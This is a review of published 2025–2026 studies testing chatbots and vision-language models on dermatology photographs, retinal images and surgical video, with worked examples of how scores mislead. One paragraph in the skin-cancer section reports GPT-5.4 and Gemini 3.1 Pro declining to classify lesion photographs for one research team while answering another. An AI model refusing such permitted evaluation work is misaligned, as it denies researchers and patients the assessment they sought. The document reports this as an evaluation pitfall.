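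GPT-4o was more likely to diagnose melanoma on dermoscopy images, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was less likely to do so. Some lesions had no dermoscopy image, so the two sets of cases were not identical.

### Chatbots on biopsy-confirmed cancers

*From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) showed three chatbots 100 close-up photographs and asked whether each lesion was benign or malignant. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 52 dermoscopy images. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) asked for the three most likely diagnoses on 656 photographs and counted a reply as positive if any of the three was a cancer. The last column averages sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would give 50%.

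| Model | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 photographs | 48% | 82% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 | 100 photographs | 48% | 94% | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 100 photographs | 52% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 dermoscopy images | 38% | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 dermoscopy images | 15% | 100% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 dermoscopy images | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 656 photographs | 67% | 42% | 55% |
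| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 656 photographs | 81% | 23% | 52% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found 15% of the cancers in one test and 81% in another. The tests used different images and asked for different kinds of answer. One asked for a single word and the other for a list of three diagnoses, which left room to mention cancer as a possibility. In both tests the model was poor at telling cancers from harmless lesions, which sensitivity (the share of cancers found) does not show on its own.

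Specificity may be higher in ordinary use than in these tests. Doctors seldom biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so the benign lesions in the tests are probably harder to judge than most moles that patients photograph.

All three models in the test by Andrei and colleagues missed the same 20 of the 50 cancers. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared only six or seven misses, and asking a second chatbot would have helped more. Gemini 3's average confidence was 85% when it missed a cancer.

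Whether a chatbot answers depends on how and where someone asks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to classify the photographs for Andrei and colleagues, but both answered Güler and colleagues. An evaluator therefore has to count refusals in the same product that patients will use. Dedicated skin-cancer apps may not be safer, since Andrei and colleagues cite earlier research in which such apps often had poor sensitivity.

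A cancer's appearance also affects whether a model detects it. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, ChatGPT-5 detected 63.4% of basal cell carcinomas, a common and usually slow-growing skin cancer, in photographs. It detected 81.4% of those without a crust but only 35.9% of those with one.

### How an overall score hides a gap between skin tones

The 656 photographs come from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection that Stanford researchers published in 2022 because most skin image sets contained few patients with dark skin. They sorted patients into three groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Fitzpatrick designed the scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough measure of colour.

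Bhagwat and colleagues gave a model 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first in its list, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if absent. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the 171 cancers.

| Skin type | Cancers | Mean score | Cancers missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 49 | 2.10 | 5 to 14 (10–29%) |
| III–IV | 74 | 2.09 | 13 (18%) |
| V–VI | 48 | 0.65 | 28 to 37 (58–77%) |
| All | 171 | 1.69 | 55 (32%) |

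The ranges follow from the published figures. Gemini left out 55 cancers, 42 of them in the lightest and darkest groups combined and 13 in the middle group. It averaged 2.10 points on the 49 cancers in the lightest group, or about 103 points in total. Even at 3 points each, that takes at least 35 correct lists, so Gemini missed at most 14 cancers in that group. At least 28 of the 42 omissions were therefore in the darkest group. The upper limit of 37 comes from applying the same reasoning to the darkest group's 31 points.

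Overall, Gemini listed the right cancer in 68% of cases. That figure conceals a rate of 82% for skin types III–IV and at most 42% for types V–VI. A less diverse test would hide the gap almost completely. If only 5% of the cancers were on the darkest skin, the mean score would be

0.95 × 2.09 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 2.02,

barely below the score for lighter skin alone.

ChatGPT 5.2 showed a similar drop, from 1.37 and 1.45 in the lighter groups to 0.69 in the darkest. Stating the patient's skin type in the prompt didn't significantly improve either model's accuracy. The groups may have had different kinds of cancer, and the analysis didn't separate the effect of cancer type from that of skin colour, so skin colour itself may not be the cause.

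*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested the model on dermoscopy images of 460 biopsy-confirmed lesions, with equal numbers from five skin-tone groups. It reports broadly consistent performance, with no systematic decline in darker skin. Its figures support the lack of decline better than the consistency. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 recognised 70 of 86 cancers (81%) as malignant in the two darkest groups, but only 60 of 144 (42%) in the three lighter ones. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. The model also correctly called a somewhat smaller share of harmless lesions benign on darker skin (50% against 59%), so part of the explanation is that it answered "malignant" more often there.

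The direction of the gap can therefore change with the type of image and the collection. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), an older study of common rashes, reports weaker results on darker skin for the dermatology model SkinGPT-4. A clinic can't assume from these studies that a model is fair or unfair to its own patients. To find out, it needs to test the model on enough confirmed cancers in each group. With 48 cancers, the margin of error for a sensitivity near 50% is about ±14 points.

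### The mix of conditions

Many skin collections consist mainly of cancers and moles, while ordinary clinics also see a lot of eczema, infections and other rashes. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mismatch matters. Their classifier, trained on cancer collections, scored 62% across eight kinds of growth. On a collection of mostly rashes and infections, it scored 21% across seven broad categories, where guessing would give 14%. Across four classifiers, the gap between skin tones within DDI was 10 to 18 points, and the group with the worst results varied.

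They conclude that the mix of conditions matters more than skin tone, but the two effects are not on the same scale. The skin-tone test had only two possible answers, which leaves less room for scores to fall, and each group had only 55 to 77 test images. None of the four was a chatbot. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, using a different model and 2,500 cases from 22 clinics, which makes the finding more convincing.

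Chatbots can do well at identifying a common rash. According to *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, ChatGPT-5 was 93.1% accurate at judging whether a photograph showed psoriasis, compared with 61.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 100% for three dermatologists. These results don't show how well chatbots detect melanoma.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* uses a broader mix of patients' own photographs. It compares each model with one dermatologist, using two others as the reference. Gemini 3 Flash's first diagnosis appeared on at least one reference dermatologist's list in 55.1% of comparisons, and the compared dermatologist's did in 58.1%. The 78 cases had no biopsies, so the test measures agreement rather than correctness. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details lowered Gemini's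 figure to 50.6% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 43.2% to 50.0%. Evaluators should therefore give a model the same information that the finished product will give it.

A model with specialised training can still answer poorly. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that SkinVL, a dermatology model, scored 10.1% on a collection of skin photographs, while a simple classifier attached to SkinVL's own image encoder scored 58.9%. The classifier had the advantage of training on that collection, but its score shows that the encoder captured useful information that SkinVL's written answers didn't reflect.

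### IMCBench and its simulated patients

A patient with a worrying mole needs to know whether to see a doctor, and how soon. Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *IMCBench*, tested eight leading models on this in 1,240 conversations covering 53 skin conditions. No real patients took part. The team built each conversation in four steps:

1. They took a DDI photograph and had a language model describe the lesion in everyday words.
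2. They matched the photograph with one of 97 artificial health records.
3. They gave the patient a goal, such as finding out whether treatment was necessary, and a personality made up of eleven traits, including anxiety, trust and accuracy in describing symptoms.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patient and sent the photograph within its first three messages. The model under test could see the photograph and the health record, and had instructions not to give a definitive diagnosis.

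Each of the eight models had 155 conversations. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

| Model | Overall | Safety | Accuracy | Use of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.61 | 3.86 | 3.40 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.30 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 3.60 |
| Nova 2 Lite Think | 3.20 | 3.46 | 3.03 | 3.12 |
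| Nova 2 Lite | 3.12 | 3.00 | 3.14 | 3.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.19 | 2.69 | 3.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.01 | 3.42 | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.99 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 3.04 |

"Accuracy" here mainly means describing the lesion well. An answer that describes the lesion well but misdiagnoses it scores higher than one that gives the correct diagnosis without a good description. "Safety" means advising the patient to see a doctor with suitable urgency. The scoring doesn't penalise unnecessary referrals of harmless lesions unless they are alarmist, so a model that referred everybody could score well on safety. This may partly explain the Llama models' results.

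The average safety score was lower for cancers (3.24) than for benign lesions (3.51), although accuracy was about the same for both. Only 28.7% of conversations about a cancer scored 4 or more for safety, compared with 53.8% of those about a benign lesion. The share with very low safety scores was about 14% in both groups. The typical fault was a conditional referral, such as advice to see a doctor if the mark hadn't improved in one or two weeks. A patient whose cancer looked a little better by then might never go.

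In a separate set of conversations, removing the photograph lowered the safety score by only 0.18 points on average, and removing the health record lowered it by 0.23. Much of the safety score therefore depends on general caution rather than on reading the image. In another experiment, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, blurred or badly lit photographs lowered accuracy from 3.29 to 2.63 when the patient described the lesion well, and left safety unchanged. Accuracy was similarly low (2.58) when the photograph was good but the patient's description was vague and inaccurate, which suggests that the models took part of their description from the patient's words.

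The team checked the scoring against clinicians on only 35 conversations. After the team adjusted the scoring rules, the two judges' average safety score came within one point of the clinicians' average in 88.6% of them. But the team had used the same conversations to make the adjustments, so agreement on new ones may be lower. The judges may also have favoured their own conversations. Xenochristou and colleagues don't report scores by skin tone, although DDI's labels would allow it.

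### Retinal photographs and OCT

A retinal photograph shows blood vessels, bleeding and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. An OCT scan shows the retina in cross-section, so it can reveal swelling that a single colour photograph can't. The most important area to examine is the macula, which provides sharp central vision.

*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a study of 600 patients with diabetes in which ophthalmologists referred 45 from photographs alone and 75 once they also had OCT scans. A model that reads every photograph correctly would still miss many patients who need a specialist.

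Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is the usual test case for eye images. Evaluators set three tasks. In screening, the model decides whether an eye has the disease, or has enough of it to need a referral. In staging, it judges how far the disease has advanced. In image-quality assessment, it judges whether the photograph is clear enough for either task.

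### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) asked models to separate healthy eyes from eyes with any retinopathy, then repeated the test on photographs from another collection. The last two rows show results for classifiers that the team trained on the first collection, using the image encoders of two medical models.

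| Model | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| MedSigLIP with a trained classifier | 94.4% | 83.7% |
| EyeCLIP with a trained classifier | 88.2% | 55.4% |

In both samples shown to the chatbots, 67.4% of the eyes had retinopathy. Always answering "disease" would therefore have been more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the second collection and within 7 points of Gemini 3 Flash. On the first collection, GPT-5.2 correctly classified 99.6% of healthy eyes but, by implication, found only about 67% of the diseased ones, which is the wrong balance for screening.

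*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ten collections but only open models. The table gives the average AUROC, which here is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one.

| Task | General chat models | Medical chat models | Classifiers on general image encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diabetic retinopathy | 0.685 | 0.868 | 0.867 |
| Retinopathy that needs referral | 0.651 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
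| Signs of glaucoma | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.742 |

Medical training clearly helped the chat models with retinopathy, unlike in many of the broader benchmarks. It hardly helped with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that doctors can't diagnose from a photograph alone. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an earlier benchmark on which general models scored close to chance on glaucoma, so the newer open models have improved only a little.

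Software built solely for retinopathy screening has stronger results on the same kind of case. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* reports an AUROC of 0.936 for one system on retinopathy that needs referral, with 90.5% sensitivity and 91.6% specificity. In the study of 600 patients, another system reached 97.8% sensitivity and 98.4% specificity, although only about 45 of them had disease that needed referral. These figures come from different patients, cameras and definitions, so the difference between two AUROCs isn't the true gap in performance. They still give a clinic far more reason to trust a dedicated system than a chatbot. The classifiers in *FOCUS* are a weaker comparison, because Restrepo, Wu and colleagues trained only a simple final step on top of fixed image encoders.

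### How one stage changes the referral

The international scale for diabetic retinopathy has five stages: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels grow. A common rule is to refer patients who are at the moderate stage or above, or whose macula looks swollen.

An eye with only microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) has mild disease, but even one small haemorrhage makes it moderate. A model that overlooks the haemorrhage grades the disease one stage too low, and the patient waits for the next routine screening instead of seeing a specialist.

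Suppose two models each grade 1,000 eyes, of which 820 have no disease or mild disease, 120 have moderate disease, 40 severe and 20 proliferative. Both models grade all but 40 of the moderate eyes correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Calls 40 moderate eyes mild | Calls 40 moderate eyes severe |
| Exact stage correct | 96% | 96% |
| Within one stage | 100% | 100% |
| Eyes needing referral that get one | 140 of 180 (78%) | 180 of 180 (100%) |

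Model B's mistakes can also do harm, because 40 patients may take urgent appointments that others need. But model A leaves 40 patients without a referral, and neither accuracy figure shows this. *Causal-RetiGraph* (2026), for instance, reports that a task-specific system got 80.8% of stages exactly right and 93.3% right to within one stage. A clinic would also need to know how many errors crossed the line between mild and moderate.

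The threshold for referral depends on the guideline. English screening rules generally treat a few haemorrhages away from the macula as background disease, which doesn't require a referral. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) compared the English definitions with the international table of 2017. Among the eyes in one collection for which both gave a referral decision, the decisions differed for 26.8%, assuming no swelling of the retina. A model could follow one guideline perfectly and appear to fail a test based on the other.

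There is little evidence on how well current vision-language models stage retinopathy. GPT-4o graded severity no better than chance on GMAI-MMBench in 2024, and the newer comparisons by Nouyed and colleagues and in *FOCUS* reduce the stages to a yes-or-no question. Rovai and Rovai did include current models, but they tested written grading rules with gaps or overlaps rather than images. Models that answered without deliberating mostly chose a category without mentioning the problem with the rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 pointed it out far more often.

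### OCT questions and unreadable photographs

Tests of OCT reading are newer. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* (2026) introduces OCT-Bench, which tests separately whether a model can identify a structure, interpret it, and reason about the patient. The separation is useful because a model may give the right treatment for macular swelling without being able to detect the swelling in a scan. *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests six models, including ChatGPT-5.5, on 226 questions about retinal cases. A third of the questions involve no image, so only the score on the other 151 is evidence of how well a model reads scans.

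Image quality has received less attention than disease. *FOCUS* tests whether models stay accurate on poorer photographs, but it uses only two Brazilian collections and doesn't test whether models can recognise an unusable photograph. The type of camera may also matter. On the one collection taken with a phone-based camera, image encoders made for eye images had an average AUROC 0.16 lower than general ones, though the patients in that collection also differed from those in the others.

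A test of a screening model should include unreadable photographs, because disease may be what makes them unreadable, as when a cataract blurs the picture. *HierarchiRetina* (2026), which describes a task-specific system, counts any photograph that is too poor to grade as a referral. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 photographs are unreadable, and 20 of those show eyes that need a specialist. A model that calls all 100 healthy would miss all 20, and an evaluator who had removed the unreadable photographs would never find out.

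## Testing on surgical images and video

In a 2026 test on short clips of surgical video, the best general model answered 52% of the questions correctly, and surgeons answered 65%. Models are better at naming what is visible than at judging whether an operation is going safely. No study has shown that AI guidance during an operation prevents injuries. The newest models in the main comparisons include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't show how well Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do.

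### From naming an instrument to warning of danger

The table lists the usual tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Task | Typical question | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Which instruments are visible? | Usually one clear frame |
| Anatomy | Is this tube the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder? | The surrounding organs, and often what earlier cutting uncovered |
| Action | Is the hook cutting tissue or holding it aside? | A few seconds of movement |
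| Phase | Which stage has the operation reached? | The order of the earlier steps |
| Safety step | Is the anatomy clear enough to cut? | Several views and an agreed standard |
| Danger | Is the surgeon about to cut the wrong structure? | All of the above, before the cut |

A single frame can show a pool of blood but not whether the bleeding has stopped. An instrument may hide a structure that was visible two seconds earlier. Yet the four earlier surgical question sets listed in *SurgViVQA* (2025) all use single images.

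Researchers often score these tasks with F1, as they do open answers, but they count frames instead of shared words. If scissors appear in 10 frames, and a model labels 8 frames as showing scissors but only 4 of them do, then half of its labels are correct. It has found 40% of the frames with scissors, and its F1 is 44%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all instruments or phases, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

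In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) measured how much video helps. Their surgical model recognised the phases of gallbladder removal with a macro-F1 of 55.3% from single frames and 78.9% from clips. On videos from Heidelberg, using clips raised the score from 47.1% to 71.4%.

Frames sampled from a clip can miss a brief event, just as sampled CT slices can miss a nodule. If a model receives eight evenly spaced frames from an 80-second clip, a surgical cut that lasts two seconds has a 20% chance of appearing in one of them.

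### Question sets that reward guessing

The best-known surgical question set, Cholec80-VQA, comes from *Surgical-VQA* (2022). Its roughly 43,000 question-answer pairs were made from existing instrument and phase labels for 40 videos of gallbladder removal. The short-answer version has only 14 possible answers: eight phases, two instrument states and four instrument counts.

Trained models soon scored about 90% on Cholec80-VQA. *Surgical-LLaVA* (2024) reports 92.2% on it, but less than 70% on two other surgical datasets. A high score on Cholec80-VQA mainly shows that a model has learned a short list of labels for one operation.

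*Advancing Surgical VQA with Scene Graph Knowledge* (2023) used one of those other sets, which covers robotic kidney surgery, and found that a text-only model could beat one that also received the images. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated a likely reason, which is that the wording of a question can hint at its answer. A typical question is "What action is the bipolar performing?" Surgeons use bipolar forceps to seal blood vessels, so the instrument's name suggests the answer.

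The team replaced such names with a box, an arrow, a position or a description such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand". Five models trained on the original questions scored 3.7 to 8.0 points lower on the revised ones. Unfamiliar wording may explain part of that drop, but it can't explain why the models did almost as well without the image as with it on the original questions about actions and their targets.

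### Scores by task

*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on SurgKnowBench, which has 376,602 samples from seven kinds of operation. For each task, the table gives the best score and the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Kinds of operation | Measure | Best model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming instruments | 5 | Macro-F1 | 26.1% | 13.5% |
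| Drawing a box around each instrument | 1 | F1 | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| Recognising the action | 1 | Macro-F1 | 27.1% | 17.6% |
| Instrument, action and target together | 1 | Macro-F1 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Recognising the phase | 7 | Accuracy | 24.8% | 29.9% |
| Judging a safety step | 1 | Kappa | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Rating the surgeon's skill | 1 | Kappa | 0.14 | 0.00 |

On the last two tasks, even the best model agreed with the experts only slightly more than expected by chance. When identifying surgical phases, every model did worse than if it had always named the most common phase.

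These scores are weak evidence of how the leading models perform, because the only commercial models tested were the small GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models are better at identifying surgical phases. On single frames of gallbladder removal, Perez and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 47.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.0% for GPT-5.1, compared with 17.0% for the small Qwen3-VL-8B.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data* (2025) reports that six older models did roughly as well on basic perception questions about bowel surgery as on similar questions about everyday images, so the unusual look of surgical scenes may not be the main obstacle.

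Zhang and colleagues also gave models a tool for outlining objects and a searchable library of surgical textbooks, guidelines and videos. In a matched comparison of five models, the tools improved instrument naming by 1.4 to 9.7 points. On the safety step, kappa rose for three models and fell for two, by as much as 0.135. Text from a guideline sometimes led a model to abandon a correct reading of the image.

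SUREON covers more kinds of surgery. Perez and colleagues made its 340 questions from narrated teaching videos of 69 procedures. They first removed candidate questions that text-only models answered consistently, and surgeons then checked the rest.

| Reader | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 64.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 31.8% |
| SUREON-VLM, the team's own model | 48.2% | 19.1% |
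| GPT-5.1 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.1% | 27.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Random guessing | 14.6% | 14.6% |

The differences among the top three models are not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored twice the chance level without the video, so the filtering didn't remove every clue. Adding the video raised its score by 44.8 points on describing an action but lowered it by 2.7 points on explaining the action's purpose.

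Surgeons also found it hard to explain actions, scoring 35.1%, compared with 96.5% for describing them. The reference answers come from a narrator who knew the whole case, while the typical clip for explanation questions lasts under ten seconds. The highest realistic score on these questions is therefore probably well below 100%.

### General models against specialists

The broadest comparison is *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (Rau, Endo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 11 models and 17 tasks, using 13 datasets from open, keyhole and robotic surgery. GPT-4o did best overall, and better than the near-chance surgical scores on GMAI-MMBench in 2024 might suggest. But its F1 score for naming instruments in the Heidelberg videos was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for a specialist model trained on videos from the same collection.

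Specialist models can lose their advantage at another hospital. Rau and colleagues trained one on videos from Strasbourg and tested it on the Heidelberg videos, where it scored below GPT-4o, which had not been trained for the task. When given five labelled examples per instrument, the general models beat the specialist by up to 58%. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of these public videos. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of model should test both on its own recordings.

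The results on surgical errors are much weaker than they first appear. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.52 at classifying errors as bleeding, bile spillage, a burn or a perforation. Every clip contained an error, so the test didn't measure false alarms. GPT-4o did poorly at identifying when an error began and ended. Qwen2-VL scored higher on this task, but it often gave the same answer whatever the clip showed.

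### Data from one operation and a few hospitals

*Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 studies of keyhole and robotic abdominal surgery, most of which concerned specialist models. Gallbladder removal featured in 59.0% of the studies, and 70.7% used data from a single hospital. Only 10.1% tested a model on data from elsewhere. In 29.8%, researchers split the data by frame, so nearly identical images from one operation could appear in both training and test sets.

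SurgKnowBench has the same weakness. It covers seven kinds of operation, including cataract and pituitary surgery, but five of its seven tasks use only data from gallbladder removal.

A model that does well on one operation may do poorly on another. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised some phases of gallbladder removal well, such as putting the gallbladder into a bag, where the bag is a strong clue. On several phases of gastric bypass surgery, including the initial preparation, their F1 scores were below 0.03. SurgVLP, a model trained on surgical videos that included gastric bypass, did better.

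### Worked example: the critical view of safety

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon cuts the cystic duct and a nearby artery. The main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, lies close by and is easy to mistake for the cystic duct. Before cutting, the surgeon should therefore obtain the critical view of safety, which has three criteria:

1. Two, and only two, tube-like structures enter the gallbladder.
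2. The triangle between the ducts and the liver is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
3. The lower third of the gallbladder is detached from the liver.

A model must find both structures, rule out a third, and distinguish a cleared triangle from one with a thin sheet of tissue across it.

For You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Checks*, surgeons helped to divide each criterion into weighted checks. A model answers each check, and "uncertain" counts as "no". These are Claude Opus 4.5's answers on the second criterion for one frame:

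| Check | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The triangle is visible | 0.1 | Yes |
| Little fat or fibrous tissue remains in it | 0.2 | No |
| The liver is visible through it | 0.3 | Yes |
| No continuous sheet of tissue covers it | 0.2 | No |
| The camera angle and exposure are good enough | 0.1 | Yes |
| No instrument blocks the view | 0.1 | Yes |

The score is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the criterion counts as met. This matches the expert label. But the model answered "no" to both checks about leftover tissue, which is what the criterion is about. If those two answers had been right, the method would have passed a triangle that hadn't been cleared. A safer rule would require both checks to pass, so that a good camera angle couldn't make up for tissue in the way.

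Using the checks raised Claude Opus 4.5's mean average precision from 30.9% to 37.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 29.7% to 36.9%. Average precision is high when a model gives its highest scores to the frames that meet a criterion. A random ranking scores about the share of frames that meet the criterion, not 50%. Specialist systems trained on the same image collection score far higher, from 48.9% to 68.1% in the results listed in *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment* (Xu, Luo and Chen, 2026). The comparison is approximate because You and colleagues used only half of the test images.

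Accuracy alone can be very misleading. On SurgKnowBench, three models scored 71.2% with a kappa of zero, the same result they would get by always giving each criterion its most common score. GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu-32B often marked criteria as met when the experts had not, which is a more dangerous mistake. They scored 15.6% and 9.4%, below the 32.8% expected from random answers.

A wrong "yes" could reassure a surgeon who is about to cut the main bile duct. The patient may then suffer a bile leak, sepsis, repeated operations, liver damage or death. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion rather than poor technique. A model that misreads the anatomy in the same way offers no protection. A wrong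 "no" usually prolongs the operation, though further cutting can also be risky in inflamed tissue.

Even a good model's approvals can often be wrong, because surgeons may seldom achieve the complete view. Cosma and colleagues describe a set of 431 videos, of which only 4.33% showed it. At that rate, about seven in ten approvals from a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be wrong.

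### Uses after the operation

Software that works on recordings is safer because a person can check its output before anything happens to a patient. Rau and colleagues consider workflow tracking and drafting operation notes the most promising early uses of vision-language models. They base this on how well the models recognise instruments and phases, not on tests of finished notes. The gastric bypass results suggest that their view may not hold for every operation.

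The evidence from practice comes mainly from specialist software, which Cosma and colleagues review:

- **Indexing:** one program finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and saves the surrounding clip. The clip was good enough to assess the critical view in 91% of 100 videos, but in only 75% of 144 videos from four hospitals.
- **Records:** in 279 videos, automated review was better than the surgeons' written notes at documenting the critical view, with a moderate AUROC of 0.77.
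- **Training:** in a randomised trial with 18 surgeons from ten hospitals, AI-supported coaching improved their performance scores and how often they achieved the critical view.

*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest of these because the trial it reports had a control group. Its results support only the coaching programme it tested and don't extend to coaching by a general chatbot.

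### Live guidance

Live guidance has to work within moments, despite smoke and blood, and a surgeon may act on it before anyone can check it. Of the 39 reports on anatomy and safety software that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 described only offline or internal tests. Six were small feasibility studies in the operating theatre, and one followed a system after its introduction. None of the reports showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

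In one of the theatre studies, software detected the critical view in 33 of the 34 operations where surgeons said they had achieved it, and correctly detected no critical view in the other six. Its specificity was 100%, but because this rests on only six operations, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 61%. All 40 operations were planned, so the study left out many of the inflamed gallbladders where surgeons most need help.

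Other systems colour the areas where cutting is safe or dangerous. One system's F1 score for safe areas fell from 0.70 in development to 0.58 in outside testing, and it found only 52% of the safe area, although its overall accuracy was 92%. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" near the bile duct. Cosma and colleagues report that an alert-zone system increased safe choices of cutting site from 58% to 90% in a randomised pilot with recorded video.

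Guidance can also make a surgeon's answer worse. In another experiment with recordings, coloured overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers judged 70% of those changes safer, so about 8% of all answers changed without becoming safer.

Live warnings are hard to design and test because injuries are rare. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals, or at most about four in 1,000. A warning system that wrongly sounded in 5% of safe operations would give about 50 false alarms in the same 1,000. A trial would need about 16,000 operations in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that guidance halves the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%.

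## Testing the model with clinicians and patients, and after release

A model's score doesn't predict how well people will do with its help, because they may ignore the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

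The gap was larger for members of the public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. Both studies used older models and no images, so the gap may differ for a current model that reads scans.

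### How two sets of errors combine

Suppose a clinician and a model each answer the same 1,000 questions. The clinician gets 800 right and the model 850.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 130 | 70 |

The clinician then sees the model's answers. If the clinician switches to the model's answer in a share *a* of the 130 cases where only the model is right, and in a share *b* of the 80 cases where only the clinician is right, the number of right answers becomes

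800 + 130a − 80b.

A clinician who could always tell which answer was right would score 930. One who accepts half of the model's good corrections and half of its bad ones would score 825, which is less than the model scores alone. One who accepts 30% of the good corrections and 60% of the bad ones would score 791, which is less than the clinician scores without the model.

A different model could also score 850 but make mostly the same mistakes as the clinician. If it were right on only 60 of the cases the clinician got wrong, even perfect judgement would raise the total only to 860. An evaluator choosing a model for second opinions should therefore compare its errors with the clinician's case by case.

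*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, largely because people and models made different mistakes. But a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a model's fluent explanation.

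### Four ways to test a model in use

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Clinicians interpret stored cases with and without the model | How the model changes their answers and speed | Behaviour on a busy shift, or effects on patients |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' care involves the model | Whether using the model causes better or worse results | Results for another version or another way of working |
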